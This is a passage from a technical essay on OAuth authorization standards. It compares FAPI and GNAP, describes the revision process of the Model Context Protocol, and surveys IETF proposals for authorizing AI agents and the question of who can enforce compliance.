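|---|---|---|
| Which clients may connect? | Public and confidential | Confidential only |
| How does the request reach the server? | Usually through the browser | Directly from the client |
| How does the client identify itself? | Several methods, including a shared secret | A signed statement or a certificate |
| Are access tokens bound to a key? | Recommended | Required |
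| Does the reply name its issuer? | One of several defences | Required |
| How long may a code last? | Ten minutes recommended as the limit | One minute |

In a *pushed authorization request* (the second row), the client sends the redirect URI, scope and PKCE challenge directly to the authorization server and receives a short reference in return. The browser carries only the reference, so an attacker who edits the link can't alter the redirect URI or delete the challenge. The attacker also can't push a new request in the client's name without the client's credentials.

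FAPI also benefited from formal security analysis, which OAuth 2.0 lacked in 2012. In 2019, Daniel Fett, Pedram Hosseyni and Ralf Küsters analysed an early version of FAPI using a model based on the 2016 one. They found attacks that bypassed FAPI's extra protections and proved a corrected design secure. The OpenID Foundation commissioned an analysis of FAPI 2.0 while it was still a draft, so the working group could fix the problems researchers found before banks implemented it.

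The Foundation runs conformance tests as well. Its test software acts as a client or server, sends correct and deliberately faulty messages, and records whether the product rejects the faulty ones. A bank that passes can publish the result as a certification. Britain's competition authority ordered the country's largest banks to open their systems to other firms, and Brazil's central bank required certification to take part in its scheme.

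There is less evidence that this improves security than its reputation suggests. In a 2023 report, Tschofenig singled out open banking as the sector that follows the advice in RFC 9700. OpenID Connect also has conformance tests, and providers that supported it did somewhat better in the 2022 compliance study, but they may already have been more careful. Formal analysis has limits too, since audience injection, discovered in 2025, affected FAPI as well.

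Under FAPI, every client needs a key or certificate that it can protect, a bank must retest when its software changes, and the national schemes also pay for a directory of approved firms. The ban on public clients would exclude most desktop agents unless their makers ran a server for them. MCP could adopt individual FAPI rules, such as the required issuer value, but not the whole profile.

### GNAP, a redesign that few services use

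The IETF also tried starting again. The Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP), which Justin Richer and Fabien Imbault edited, became RFC 9635 in October 2024. It isn't compatible with OAuth 2.0. In GNAP a client can introduce itself by its key, with no earlier registration:

1. The client sends the authorization server a signed request that describes the access it wants and the ways it can bring the user to an approval page.
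2. The server replies with a web address for the user and a random value.
3. After the user approves, her browser returns to the client with a reference and a hash.
4. The client checks the hash, then sends the reference in another signed request. It receives a token bound to its key by default.

The client and the server each compute the hash from four values, joined by line breaks:

hash = BASE64URL(SHA-256(client's random value, server's random value, reference, address of the first request))

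The first two values tie the reply to one particular request, as `state` and PKCE do in OAuth. The last value identifies the server the client sent its first request to, so the hashes don't match if a different server produced the reply, as in the mix-up attack.

GNAP includes, from the first message, several protections that OAuth acquired over a decade. Few services have adopted it. The best-known user is Open Payments, an interface from the Interledger Foundation for sending money between accounts. By 2024 an OAuth provider could get most of the same protections by adding pushed authorization requests, DPoP and detailed permissions to a system its customers already used. Switching to GNAP would have meant supporting both protocols for years, and client developers whose code already worked would have gained little.

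### MCP's faster revisions

MCP had four revisions within 20 months of its launch in November 2024. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI set up within the Linux Foundation. The maintainers still decide the technical content. Under the July 2026 changes, each proposal is a file in the protocol's public repository, with a numbered discussion and a sponsor. In the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), Paul Carleton said that the maintainers publish a list of priorities, spend no effort on proposals outside it, and require a maintainer to sponsor each proposal.

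This is much quicker than seeking agreement on an open mailing list:

| Change | Public starting point | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth: issuer value against mix-up | 2016 | March 2022 |
| OAuth: one set of security advice | By May 2017 | January 2025 |
| MCP: separate authorization server | April 2025 | June 2025 |
| MCP: client ID metadata documents | July 2025 | November 2025 |

The correction in the third row began with a blog post by Aaron Parecki. About a week after MCP published its first framework, he criticised it for expecting each MCP server to act as its own authorization server. The comparison makes MCP look better than it should, because its maintainers could borrow answers that the IETF had spent years working out. Even so, they didn't adopt all of those answers quickly. The issuer value was already three years old when MCP published that first framework, and the protocol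 took another 16 months to adopt it.

A new rule protects nobody until programs follow it:

time exposed = time until the rule appears + time until the program follows it

MCP has shortened the first part and may have lengthened the second. The July revision removed sessions and the opening handshake, and changed how servers ask clients for more information. The same release included the issuer check, listed among the minor changes. A client can adopt that check without the larger changes, but a developer who puts those off may put off the security fixes too.

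Every MCP request now includes the protocol revision the client is using, and a server that doesn't support that revision must return an error. This helps only a little, because the version number describes the MCP server, while many of the flaws are in the authorization server, which has no MCP version.

Under the deprecation policy of July 2026, a feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months after the maintainers deprecate it. An early method of connecting to remote servers, which they deprecated in March 2025, was still in the specification 16 months later. Something similar happened with OAuth before it became a standard. Facebook built its service on draft 12 of OAuth 2.0 and Dailymotion on draft 11, and developers had to work with those drafts.

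Fast revision is still the better choice when a new rule applies to clients. A few assistants account for much of MCP's use, so updating each one can protect its users across thousands of servers. Rules for servers have to be adopted by thousands of operators, many of whom won't read a changelog. MCP's maintainers could help them by publishing security corrections separately from new features, so that operators can apply the corrections without rewriting their servers.

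### Proposals for agents

On 1 June 2026 the OAuth working group held a meeting about agents because it couldn't keep up with the proposals. George Fletcher, who had used Claude to find and sort them, counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation alone. Several unrelated proposals shared the abbreviation AIP. Fletcher asked how many of the drafts anyone had deployed and how many a model had written, and recalled one that "didn't end up saying anything".

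The chair, Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, responded that existing drafts would come first and that a new one would need discussion on the mailing list and people willing to build it. Fletcher doubted that a broader charter would help if the same three people did all the work. The group's charter, which appears with IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, now covers authorization for automated agents that act across several organisations.

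These are the main efforts:

| Work | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent authentication and authorization, WIMSE group | A guide to combining existing standards | Adopted by the group in 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens, OAuth group | The user's identity and the context of a request, carried through one organisation's services | Due for submission in December 2026 |
| Identity chaining, OAuth group | The same kind of information, carried between organisations | Group draft |
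| Refresh token expiration, OAuth group | A notice to the client of when the user's approval ends | Group draft |
| AAuth, Dick Hardt | A new protocol for agents | Three deployments in June 2026 |

The first began as *AI-Auth*, the draft mentioned earlier among the proposals on delegation. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work for companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta, wrote it under the title *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The IETF group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), which deals with how programs prove their identity to each other, has since adopted it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the draft, but the text may still change a great deal.

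Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a *workload*, the usual term for a running program that needs an identity. The agent gets exactly one identifier, written like a web address, and a short-lived credential tied to a key. It uses OAuth to get a user's permission. The language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that injected instructions can't make it reveal them. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern", but 29% of the MCP servers in the May 2026 count rely on them or on other static tokens.

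A user gives an agent a *mission* in ordinary language, which must then be turned into a list of permissions. The draft expects this to happen in a planning step but leaves the method out of scope. The step is important because an agent asked to find a free afternoon could end up requesting the right to delete events.

Yaron Sheffer, who had opened the discussion of Hammer's post 14 years earlier, gave the work "a definite yes" at the WIMSE group's meeting that June. According to IETF's *minutes interim 2026 wimse 01* (2026), he also thought it read like a "shopping list of standards" and didn't make clear how the WIMSE and OAuth parts fit together.

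Outside the IETF, the OpenID Foundation published a white paper on identity for AI agents in October 2025. It found existing standards adequate for an agent that works within one organisation while its user is present, but less adequate for agents that work without the user present or hand tasks to agents in other organisations. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper for a project that would show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents.

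### A profile of OAuth or a new protocol

Kasselman and colleagues argue for reusing existing mechanisms, because many agent projects unknowingly reinvent them and the results won't work together. Companies already run OAuth servers, their administrators know how to cut off an OAuth client, and researchers have spent a decade looking for attacks on the protocol. A new protocol would need the same scrutiny, and a sounder design isn't enough to make services switch, as GNAP shows.

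The strongest dissent comes from Hardt, who edited the 2012 standard and co-edits OAuth 2.1. He told the June meeting that OAuth "doesn't have the right foundation for what we need", but advised people to keep using it if it meets their needs. In AAuth, his proposed replacement, an agent signs its requests with its own key and needs no prior registration, a design that resembles both GNAP and OAuth 1.0. Fletcher, who isn't proposing a replacement, agreed that the `sub` and `act` fields are too simple to describe how agents act for people.

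Pieter Kasselman suggested that the two sides were working on different timescales. Extensions can help existing deployments within months, while replacing infrastructure may take nearly ten years. This seems right, but it doesn't settle which problems need which approach. A useful test is whether a server that ignores an extension leaves the user less safe than she believes. A notice of when a grant expires can be an ordinary extension, because an old server just omits it. But if one server ignores a limit on how far an agent may pass on its authority, the limit fails for the whole chain. Features like this need either a profile that makes them mandatory or a new protocol that old servers can't process as the old one.

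Bjorn Hjelm complained at the same meeting that he was looking at many solutions to a problem nobody had agreed on. AAuth's three deployments are hard to compare with anything until the drafts define the same tasks.

### Who can require compliance

The IETF can't make anyone follow its standards, and the Linux Foundation has no power over most MCP servers. Large providers have often set the direction instead. In 2012 Hammer complained that the group was leaving Facebook and Twitter to set the example for everyone else. When Egor Homakov later found a flaw in Facebook's OAuth service, he took his proposals to Facebook because "they are the biggest provider and their decisions matter" (Dark Reading, *The Road to Hell Is Authenticated by Facebook*).

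The makers of popular assistants are now in a similar position. Anthropic's directory already requires OAuth from remote servers that need a login. Anthropic could also test each server's redirect matching and PKCE before listing it, and again later. Users can still add an unlisted server by pasting in its address, so the assistant itself would have to refuse unsafe connections. A company that did this alone would annoy its users, who could switch to an assistant that still connected. The leading companies would have to agree on a date to start refusing, as browser makers have done when dropping old forms of encryption.

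Regulators can set a legal deadline for conformance, as they did for open banking, but only in sectors they supervise, and most MCP servers are outside those sectors. Large buyers have more reach. A company can require conformance in its contracts and block assistants that don't conform at its identity provider, and suppliers who make the change for one customer will usually ship it to all. Makers of OAuth software may be able to do the most with the least effort, because a safer default for client registration would reach every server that installs the update.

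FAPI has a conformance test with public results. MCP's maintainers also have a conformance suite, but they use it mainly to test the development kits. A company that wants to check a supplier's authorization server can run OAuch, the tool from the 2022 study. OAuch covers many of the underlying OAuth rules, but it predates MCP.
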